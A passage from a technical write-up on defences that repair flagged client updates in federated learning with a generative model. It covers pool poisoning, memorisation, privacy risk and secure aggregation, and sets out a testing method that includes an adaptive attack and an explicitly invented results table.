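Repair, like purification, assumes that a model trained on clean examples will not reproduce harmful ones. This assumption is false in purification when the generator can produce an adversarial image, and in repair when the latent code can represent the poison. The attack on MagNet also suggests that keeping the CVAE secret is not enough. Colluding clients could train a similar network on updates from their own clean data, though the copy would probably be worse because they do not see the other clients' updates.

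The comparison is imperfect, and the differences do not all favour the same side:

| | Image purification | Repair | Easier in repair for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one output | Decides the answer for one image | Makes up one share of an average | Defender |
| Attacker's feedback | Can often test a copy of the whole system | Sees the next global model, which mixes all clients | Defender |
| Limit on the input | Must still look like the original image | Can be any vector that serves the attack | Attacker |
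| What the model should recover | A clean image under small changes | An honest update that may not be there at all | Attacker |

Randomness is also less useful in repair than in diffusion purification, where it accounts for much of the resistance to attack. A server that decodes the mean latent code uses no randomness. Drawing random codes would make single replacements less predictable, but averaging over clients and rounds would cancel much of the variation.

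The image tests show that a learned model can perform almost perfectly against existing attacks and fail almost completely against one designed to defeat it, but the percentages from those tests do not predict how often repair would fail.

### Poison in the training pool

The linear CVAE from the section on training shows what happens when malicious updates get past the detector and into the pool. Suppose the KL weight is 1 and the poison shifts each malicious update by 3 units in a direction in which honest updates do not vary:

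| Poisoned share of the pool | Share of the deviation that the network keeps | Reconstruction error of a poisoned update |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 0% | 8.5 |
| 6.6% | 10% | 6.4 |
| 15% | 56% | 1.2 |

The poisoned shares of the pool, 2.6% and 6.6%, come from the earlier sorting example with 20 and 40 attackers. The network still removes the poison when the share is 2.6%, but at 15% it returns more than half of it, as if it were normal variation. If the server also uses the reconstruction error for detection, more poisoned updates pass as the error falls, which further raises the poisoned share.

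To detect this, the server can keep a fixed set of reference updates, ideally from clients it knows to be honest, and reconstruct them after every retraining. If the reconstructions change abruptly, or the network begins to reproduce a new direction, something in the pool has changed. The server cannot tell from this check whether the cause is an attack or a group of honest clients with new data.

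One remedy is to limit how many updates each client contributes to the pool. This stops a very active attacker from dominating the pool, but it does not change the poisoned share if all clients take part equally often. An attacker with many fake accounts can get around the limit.

Another remedy is to hold each update back for ten rounds and discard it if the detector flags its sender during that time. If the detector catches a random 90% of malicious updates, a persistent attacker would almost never get an update into the pool. However, with a 5% false-positive rate, the server would also discard about 40% of honest updates, because that is each honest client's chance of being flagged at least once in ten rounds. If the detector's mistakes are not random, the delay does not stop an attacker that the detector always misses, and honest clients with unusual data lose the most updates.

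### Learning from the model's own output

The server might also train the next version of the CVAE on its replacements. This can happen by accident if the server stores every vector that enters the average. The CVAE then learns from its own output, which varies less than the updates it replaced.

Suppose 20% of the clients hold a rare class that shifts their updates by 3 units. The original pool contains their real updates, but the detector then begins to flag them in every round. Each time the server retrains the linear CVAE, the pool contains only the latest replacements for these clients:

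| Training | Shift in the pool | Share of the deviation kept | Shift in the new replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 65% | 2.17 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 33% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0% | 0.05 |

The clients still send updates with the full shift of 3 units, but by the fourth training almost none of it reaches the average. The decline speeds up because a network trained on a pool with a smaller shift removes more of the shift from the next updates.

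An early sign is a growing gap between the reconstruction error on the training pool and the error on newly received updates. The first falls because the network can easily rebuild its own output, while the second stays the same or rises. The spread of the replacements also shrinks from one version of the network to the next.

To prevent this, the server should label every replacement and exclude it from the pool. This stops the network from learning from its own output but does not restore the missing examples. If the detector keeps flagging the same clients, their real updates eventually drop out of a pool that covers only recent rounds, and the network forgets them anyway. Retaining some of their older accepted updates would help, though these become less accurate as the global model changes.

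### Honest clients pulled towards the majority

As the linear CVAE showed, a generative model can suppress rare contributions even if its pool contains only real, honest updates. This suppression can sustain itself. As the global model improves for most clients, their updates shrink, while clients with a class it has not learned keep sending large ones. These clients stand out more, so the detector flags them more often. If the server replaces their updates with something close to the majority's, the global model still does not learn the class.

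Some related evidence comes from *Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which studied four generators of complete networks. One of them, an autoencoder called Hyper-Representations, could not accurately rebuild the networks it was trained on, and the rebuilt networks performed worse than the originals.

Another of the four, p-diff, was trained on 300 versions of one network, saved at consecutive steps of a single training run, and produced weights close to their average. The generated networks were more accurate than the saved versions, but averaging 16 of the saved versions worked about as well. A CVAE for updates could fail in a similar way. Its replacements might improve accuracy by removing random variation while giving the server no more information than the mean of the accepted updates.

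Overall accuracy can hide harm to rare clients. On CIFAR-100, each class makes up 1% of the test images, so if accuracy on two classes falls from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy drops by only 1.2 percentage points. The 2% margin that Tsai and colleagues report could hide a loss of this size. Measuring accuracy for each class or client would reveal it, but a real server may have no test examples of a rare class. It may need to rely on clients' own reports, which attackers can falsify.

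The server can reduce the harm by blending a flagged update with its reconstruction, or by shortening the update without changing its direction, but both methods let through just as much of an attacker's update if it looks similar.

### Memorised updates and private data

A model with enough capacity can instead reproduce individual training examples too closely. Zeng and colleagues found that all four generators mostly produced copies or simple blends of their training networks. One of them, HyperDiffusion, generates small networks that represent three-dimensional shapes. Almost all of its outputs (94.4%) were within a distance of 10 from a training network, although any two training networks were at least 50 apart.

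Zeng and colleagues tried the usual remedies for this: shortening training, changing the size of the generators, adding noise to the weights and using neural-network dropout. None made the generated networks substantially more original without reducing their quality. A smaller version of G.pt, which generates digit classifiers, produced networks that differed more from its training examples, but their accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.6%.

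These results concern whole networks, and there is no equivalent study of client updates. A CVAE that encodes a flagged update also has more information than a generator that starts from random noise. But if it memorised its pool, it might replace a flagged update with a near copy of another client's. In a round with ten clients, two near copies of one client's update, plus the original, would make up three tenths of the average. The server can look for this by comparing each replacement's distance to the nearest update in the pool with the usual distance between different clients' updates.

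Memorisation also creates a privacy risk, because updates can reveal the data behind them. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a server with access to clients' gradients can create data that resembles their training examples. *Scale-MIA* describes how a malicious server can reconstruct individual users' data samples from model updates.

In ordinary federated averaging, the server can delete each update as soon as it has calculated the average. A repair defence keeps a pool of updates for many rounds, so a single break-in could expose all of them. If the CVAE has memorised some updates, deleting the pool does not remove them from the model. A hospital that withdrew from the project might have to ask the server's operator to retrain the CVAE without its updates.

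Other clients could also pose a risk. Yue and colleagues describe a "maliciously curious client" that manipulates its own gradients to obtain private information. Such a client normally sees only the global model. Replacement updates that copied one client's update would increase that update's share of the global model and might make that client's data easier to infer.

Encrypting the pool and deleting old updates limit what an intruder can steal, but they do not affect what the CVAE has learned. With differential privacy, the server limits each client's influence on the CVAE's training and adds random noise, so that the trained network would be almost the same without any one client. This conflicts with the purpose of repair, because if only one client has a certain kind of data, a CVAE with strong differential privacy cannot learn much about that client's updates.

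### The conflict with secure aggregation

Many systems avoid the privacy risk by hiding individual updates from the server. Secure aggregation is a group of cryptographic methods that reveal only the sum. In a simple version, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have the updates 5, 2 and 4. Clients 1 and 2 share the number 31, clients 1 and 3 share 18, and clients 2 and 3 share 7:

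| Client | Update | Value sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 31 + 18 = 54 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 − 31 + 7 = −22 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 − 18 − 7 = −21 |
| Sum | 11 | 11 |

The random numbers cancel, so the server gets the correct sum but learns nothing about a single update from the value it receives. As with ShieldFL's encryption, the server then can't read the updates it needs for repair. This conflict follows from the design.

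The server could form small groups of clients and treat each group's sum as one update. This protects individuals within a group, but one attacker can spoil the whole sum. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, a random group of ten has only about a 10% chance of containing no attacker. With groups of three, the chance is about 51%, but each client's update is hidden among only two others.

The defence can in principle run on hidden values, but this takes a lot of computation, as Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. Robust defences often sort updates, cluster them or compare them with a threshold. A computation on hidden values must not reveal which decision it made, so it has to take as long as the slowest possible case. Even comparing two numbers becomes relatively slow, and calculations with decimal fractions add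 further overhead.

Some systems combine secure computation with rules similar to MultiKrum. Another system, SEAR, uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides data from the rest of the machine. A CVAE could run in such an environment without rewriting the network for encrypted data, but clients would have to trust the hardware, and large networks might not fit in its memory. Cryptographic computation doesn't require that trust, but it would be slow for a CVAE because each ResNet-18 update would need billions of multiplications.

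Secure aggregation does not remove every privacy risk. *Scale-MIA*, for example, presents an attack on what it calls secure federated learning. But giving up secure aggregation to repair updates would expose individual updates directly to the server.

### Compromised clients that go unnoticed

Successful repair can hide the underlying problem. If the replacement updates are good, the global model keeps improving and the compromised client appears to take part normally, so a hospital with a hacked computer may not find out for months. Accidental faults, such as a scanner that mislabels its images, can go unnoticed in the same way. Removing suspected clients, as FLDetector does, at least makes the problem visible.

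The server's record of flags may be the only reliable sign. With the detector from the earlier example, an attacker averages nine flags in ten rounds, while an honest client averages 0.5. If the server investigates every client with at least five flags, it finds almost every attacker and has about a 0.5% chance of investigating at least one of the 80 honest clients.

This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are random. An honest client with rare data may be flagged as often as an attacker, so a client with many flags should be investigated before it is excluded. A hospital can check its software and data, but the operator of a phone network cannot inspect thousands of devices, and many phones take part too rarely to build up a record.

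A useful record includes the round, the client, the detector's score and the version of the CVAE that produced the replacement. Storing the original update too would make later checks easier but would increase the privacy risk. The server's operator also has to decide who can see the record. Lesaignoux and colleagues hide the identities and number of excluded clients from the public, partly because attackers could use this information to stay just below the detection threshold.

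Repair also requires clients to trust the server more. Lesaignoux and colleagues treat a server that secretly replaces clients' contributions as a threat their system must detect. A repairing server replaces contributions as part of its normal work, so clients can't easily distinguish a correct replacement from manipulation. Lesaignoux and colleagues' system produces cryptographic proofs that the server applied its similarity test and averaging rule correctly. At the scale they tested, generating and checking these proofs took minutes. The proofs do not cover a generative model, and proving that a replacement came from an approved CVAE would require a proof of the network's entire calculation.

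## Testing a repair defence

A repair defence combines a detector with a generative model, and a test of the whole system cannot show how much each contributes. It is therefore best to compare replacements with honest updates first, then give the generative model updates with known poison, and finally train complete models. All three steps require a simulation, in which the tester has access to the clients' clean data.

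### Why an attack success rate of 0% is not enough

Tsai and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, which shows that the replacement updates kept the backdoor out of the model. But dropping the flagged updates might also have achieved 0%, so the result doesn't show that replacing them works better.

A low ASR can also mean that the attack was weak. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six backdoor attacks on plain averaging without any defence in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets, but the attacks became much less reliable when clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. One attack, Replace, was largely ineffective on a dataset of shopping records, so a defence tested only on that combination would appear to work even if it did nothing.

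### Step 1: withheld honest updates

The tester trains a model with, say, 100 honest clients and saves their updates. The CVAE learns from 80 of these clients, and the tester withholds all updates from the other 20. In several early, middle and late rounds, the server generates a replacement $r_k$ for each withheld update $h_k$, using a CVAE trained only on earlier rounds. The accepted mean $a$ serves as the baseline, since using it as the replacement is equivalent to dropping. A suitable score is

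$$q = 1-\frac{\sum_k \lVert r_k-h_k\rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert a-h_k\rVert^2}.$$

A perfect replacement scores 1, the accepted mean scores 0, and anything worse than the mean has a negative score.

Cosine similarity is also useful, but the part that all updates share can inflate it. Suppose the accepted mean is (10, 0), the withheld update is (10, 1) and the replacement is (10, −1). The replacement has a high cosine similarity of 0.98 with the withheld update, but the accepted mean has 0.995, and the replacement's score is $q=-3$. If the accepted mean is subtracted from both the replacement and the withheld update, their cosine similarity becomes −1, because the replacement exactly reverses the client's individual contribution.

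Errors in individual replacements can cancel when the server averages them, so the tester should also compare the mean replacement with the mean withheld update, using groups as large as those the detector normally flags. It is better to form these groups from honest clients that the detector actually flags than from random clients, whose mean update is usually close to the accepted mean and leaves little to improve.

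This step cannot show whether the network removes poison. If the server encodes the withheld update to generate its replacement, a network that copied its input would score a perfect 1.

### Step 2: updates with known poison

In the second step, the tester trains each malicious client twice from the same global model, once on its clean data and once on the poisoned data. Both runs use the same random seed so that chance differences in training do not obscure the poison's effect. The clean run produces the honest counterpart $h$, the poisoned run produces the update $g$, and the difference $b=g-h$ is the poison.

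The server then repairs both updates, with the same random code if it uses one. Writing $r(h)$ and $r(g)$ for the two replacements, the tester calculates

$$s_h=\frac{\langle r(h)-a,\;h-a\rangle}{\lVert h-a\rVert^2},\qquad s_b=\frac{\langle r(g)-r(h),\;b\rangle}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The first value measures how much of the client's honest difference from the mean survives, and the second how much of the poison does. Copying the input gives 1 for both, and returning the accepted mean gives 0 for both. A perfect repair gives $s_h=1$ and $s_b=0$.

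The linear autoencoder from the section on generating replacements shows why testing with one type of poison is not enough. Its accepted mean was (1.0, 0.2), the honest counterpart was (0.4, 1.0), and the network kept only deviations in the second parameter. It retains 64% of the honest deviation. It retains only 1% of the poison (3.0, −0.3), but all of the poison (0.0, −1.0).

A network can also turn poison into a different harmful change, which $s_b$ may miss. The tester should therefore also report the total error $\lVert r(g)-h\rVert$ and compare it with $\lVert a-h\rVert$, the error from using the accepted mean. For backdoors, it helps to add the replacement to the global model and measure the ASR, since even a small remaining change may trigger the attacker's answer.

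Wan and colleagues justify their autoencoder as a way to "denoise and utilize the slightly disturbed updates". Their experiments measure only the final model's accuracy, whereas step 2 would test this claim directly.

### Step 3: complete training runs

The final step trains a global model with each of these versions:

| Version | What the server does with flagged updates | What the comparison shows |
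|---|---|---|
| No defence | Averages them unchanged | Whether the attack works |
| Dropping | Leaves them out | What the detector achieves alone |
| Mean substitution | Uses the accepted mean | Whether the code is correct |
| History-based estimate | Uses the client's last trusted update, adjusted to the current mean | Whether a CVAE is worth its cost |
| Repair | Uses the generated replacement | The effect of the CVAE |
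| Ideal repair | Uses the honest counterpart | Roughly how much repair could gain |

The dropping version should exclude flagged updates and change nothing else. The defence of Li and colleagues is a good example, because it differs from ordinary federated averaging only in this way. With equal weights, mean substitution must produce the same model as dropping, so any difference beyond rounding points to a programming error. Ideal repair is possible only in a simulation. If it is no better than dropping, the test is unsuitable because there is nothing for repair to recover.

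Even with the same detector, different versions of the defence may flag different clients after the first round, because their global models differ and so clients send different updates. The tester can avoid this by choosing in advance which clients to flag, with set rates of false positives and missed attackers. The tester can then do a second set of runs with the real detector to see how the complete system behaves.

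Khan and colleagues tested FedRecover on FEMNIST with preset error rates for the detector, which revealed a loss of accuracy that a test with perfect detection would not have shown. When the detector missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly removed 30% of the honest clients, the recovered model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% without an attack.

One comparison shows why a repair defence and its alternatives should be tested with the same resources. FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy when it asked clients for exact updates in 20% of the rounds, while retraining from scratch for the same number of rounds reached about 80%. Similarly, if repair makes each round longer, the tester should let the version that drops suspicious updates train for the same total time.

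### What to measure

The tester should measure at least overall accuracy, accuracy on classes held mainly by flagged clients, attack success rate (ASR), the detector's false-positive rate and server time. The tester should also report the share of attackers the detector misses alongside the false-positive rate.

Khan and colleagues measured how far overall accuracy can exceed the average accuracy across classes. They removed 90% of the examples from every CIFAR-10 class but one. The resulting model had an overall accuracy of 68%, but its average across the ten classes was 52%. Under attack, these fell to 48% and 27%.

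The tester should choose the rare classes before looking at the results. One rule is to include every class that has more than half of its training examples on clients the detector flags in a trial run. Per-class accuracy is imprecise when the test set is small. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class, so an accuracy of 50% on one class has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, which raises the standard error to 5 points.

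ASR also depends on which test pictures the tester counts. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label triggered CIFAR-10 pictures as "truck". If the test includes real trucks, the clean model from the earlier example, with 90% accuracy, has an ASR of about 10% instead of 1%. The tester should exclude the real trucks and report the clean model's ASR for comparison.

A result from the final round alone can mislead, because ASR may rise and fall during training. Chen and colleagues recommend averaging over the last 10% of rounds. For a run of $T$ rounds, with $K=T/10$, this gives

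$$\overline{\mathrm{ASR}}=\frac1K\sum_{t=T-K+1}^{T}\mathrm{ASR}_t .$$

They also report the standard deviation over these rounds and do the same for accuracy. In one of their tests, a backdoor reached a high ASR only when ordinary accuracy collapsed, so the operator of a real system would probably have noticed.

Tests should report memory use and the server time spent on detection, CVAE training and generation, with each time listed separately. Complexity formulas help to predict how a method scales. For example, *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists Krum's computation time as growing with the square of the number of clients, and the coordinate-wise median's as growing in proportion to the number of clients. But a formula does not show whether the CVAE finishes training before the next round, so the tester has to measure the training time.

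### Common weaknesses in published tests

In their review of 50 defence papers, Khan and colleagues identified six common weaknesses. They repeated experiments with three existing defences to see how much each one mattered:

| Weakness | Share of papers | Result from their experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on MNIST | About 30% | An attack cost the trimmed mean less than 1% accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on other data |
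| IID data | About 50% | The trimmed mean's accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as the data became more skewed |
| FedSGD, a slower training method | About 40% | An attack reduced MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% with FedSGD, but only from 98% to 96% with FedAvg |
| No tests with very many devices | 76% | With under 2% attackers among over 300,000 clients, plain averaging lost no accuracy |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | FLDetector failed against an attack designed for it |
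| No results for individual clients | 96% | Under attack, most clients had lower accuracy than the global figure |

According to the abstract, 30% of the papers use only MNIST, but the paper's list contains about six of these, or 12%. The 30% may instead be MNIST's share of all the datasets used.

These weaknesses bias the results in different directions. FedSGD exaggerates the threat by giving attackers more rounds to do damage, and so does a very high share of attackers. MNIST, IID data and simple attacks make the task easier for the defence.

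FedRecover's good results on simpler datasets, described in the section on substitutes, do not extend to harder ones. Khan and colleagues found that it restored a poisoned MNIST model to 91% accuracy, close to the original 92%, but the recovered models for FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 remained 11 and 19 percentage points below the originals.

Related defences have some of the same weaknesses. The untargeted attacks that Ben Ghali and colleagues used against FL-CLEANER were simple, such as reversing signs and adding noise, although the team made them harder to detect by keeping the malicious updates close to honest ones.

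### What to vary

A repair defence may work in one setting and fail in another, so the tester should vary at least these five factors:

| Factor | Suggested values |
|---|---|
| Attackers' share | 0%, 5%, 20%, 40% |
| Data | IID; Dirichlet 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 |
| Number of clients | 20, 100, 1,000 |
| Model | Small image network, ResNet-18 |
| Random seed | Five different seeds |

A smaller Dirichlet parameter gives more skewed data. Raj and colleagues report that most studies use only one non-IID setting, although the same defence can behave very differently under another. They recommend combining several kinds of skew, such as varying both the classes and the amount of data each client holds.

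Researchers disagree about how many attackers are realistic. Khan and colleagues use 20% in most of their tests to match earlier work. Chen and colleagues recommend 1% to 10%, because compromising many devices is expensive, and a server that picks clients at random may include few attackers in a round. They calculate that if a server picks ten of 100 clients, about 70 would have to be malicious for a round to have a 99% chance of including at least four attackers.

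The lower shares of malicious clients are particularly relevant to repair. With five malicious clients among 100, the detector from the earlier sorting example would flag, on average, 4.5 malicious and 4.75 honest updates, so about half of the repairs would replace honest updates. Higher shares are still useful for finding where the defence fails.

Testing every combination in the table would take 2,880 training runs, with six versions and five seeds for each setting. Changing one factor at a time from a standard setting takes 300. Another 30 runs can cover the combination of 40% attackers and the most skewed data, where problems are likely to make each other worse.

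FLPoison, a public benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, could save some of this work. It contains 15 attacks and 17 defences and includes tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a combination Tsai and colleagues also used. None of the 17 defences replaces flagged updates with generated ones, so the tester would have to add repair. All clients take part in every round of its experiments, and its non-IID tests use only one Dirichlet value, 0.5.

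### An attack designed for the defence

Standard attacks can show that a defence fails, but withstanding them is weak evidence that it is secure. Khan and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack on FLDetector. A malicious client predicts its next update the same way the server does, then adds a harmful change to the prediction. The size of this change is the average distance between clients' actual and predicted updates, so it does not stand out.

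FLDetector missed at least some attackers in 30 of the 32 combinations of dataset, training method and share of attackers. On MNIST with FedSGD and 20% attackers, it missed all of them and flagged 45% of the honest clients. With 100 clients, a repair defence using this detector would replace 36 honest updates and include all 20 malicious ones in the average, so even a perfect generative model could not prevent the attack.

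An attack on a repair defence should also target the generative model. If $u$ is a direction that harms the global model, a malicious client looks for the update $g$ that makes

$$\langle r(g)-a,\;u\rangle$$

as large as possible. This is the amount of harm left after the repair. The attacker can calculate how each number in $g$ affects the result and improve the update step by step, as in ordinary training. If the server uses random codes, the attacker should average over many of them. Any limit on the length of replacements must be active during the test, because it also limits the damage.

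The tester should run this attack once with full access to the CVAE and once with only a copy trained on the malicious clients' own clean updates. Full access gives a cautious estimate of the risk, and comparing the two runs shows how much protection comes from keeping the CVAE secret. In other runs, the tester should try to evade the detector and to poison the training pool before the main attack begins. For targeted attacks, $u$ can be the update that installs the backdoor most effectively.

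### Reading the results: an invented example

The following figures are invented. They describe a backdoor attack on a ten-class dataset with the same number of test images in each class. Two classes are rare in the training data and held mainly by honest clients that the detector flags by mistake. All versions with a detector use the same preset flags, and every figure is an average over five seeds.

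| Version | Overall accuracy | Eight common classes | Two rare classes | ASR | Server time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.2% | 84.0% | 60.0% | 94% | 1 s |
| Dropping | 76.0% | 85.0% | 40.0% | 1% | 3 s |
| Mean substitution | 76.0% | 85.0% | 40.0% | 1% | 3 s |
| History-based estimate | 77.2% | 84.5% | 48.0% | 1% | 3 s |
| Repair | 76.0% | 82.0% | 52.0% | 1% | 16 s |
| Ideal repair | 80.4% | 85.0% | 62.0% | 1% | – |

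The attack works without a defence, but dropping the suspicious updates is enough to stop it, so the ASR gives no reason to prefer repair. Repair raises accuracy on the rare classes by 12 points and lowers it on the common classes by 3. Overall accuracy stays the same because there are four times as many common classes. Ideal repair gains 22 points on the rare classes, so the CVAE achieves a little over half of the possible improvement.

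If the loss on the common classes also occurs without an attack, the CVAE is probably producing inaccurate replacements for honest clients. If it occurs only under attack, the replacements for malicious updates are more likely to be the cause.

The history-based estimate is a serious competitor. It gains 8 points on the rare classes, costs only half a point on the common ones and needs no generative model. Whether repair's additional 4 points are real depends on the separate runs. Suppose its advantage on the rare classes varies as follows:

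| Comparison | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair minus dropping | 14 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 9.5 to 14.5 |
| Repair minus history-based estimate | 9 | −2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 | −1.5 to 9.5 |

On the rare classes, repair is clearly better than dropping updates, but its advantage over the history-based estimate could be due to chance. In this example, hospitals that take part in every round should probably use the history-based estimate because it is simpler. Repair may be useful for phones with no trusted history, but the tester would have to show this in a separate test with new clients.

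### Acceptance checklist

A repair defence is ready for use only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its replacements are closer than the accepted mean to withheld honest updates, including those from clients with unusual data.
- Its replacements for poisoned updates are closer than the accepted mean to the honest counterparts.
- It does not noticeably reduce accuracy when nobody attacks.
- Its ASR is no higher than with dropping, in a test where the attack succeeds without a defence.
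- It improves accuracy on rare classes compared with both dropping and a history-based estimate, by more than the variation between seeds.
- Any loss on common classes is small enough for the intended use.
- These results hold on harder datasets than MNIST, on strongly non-IID data and against an attack designed for the defence.
- The server can finish detection, training and generation in the time available between rounds.
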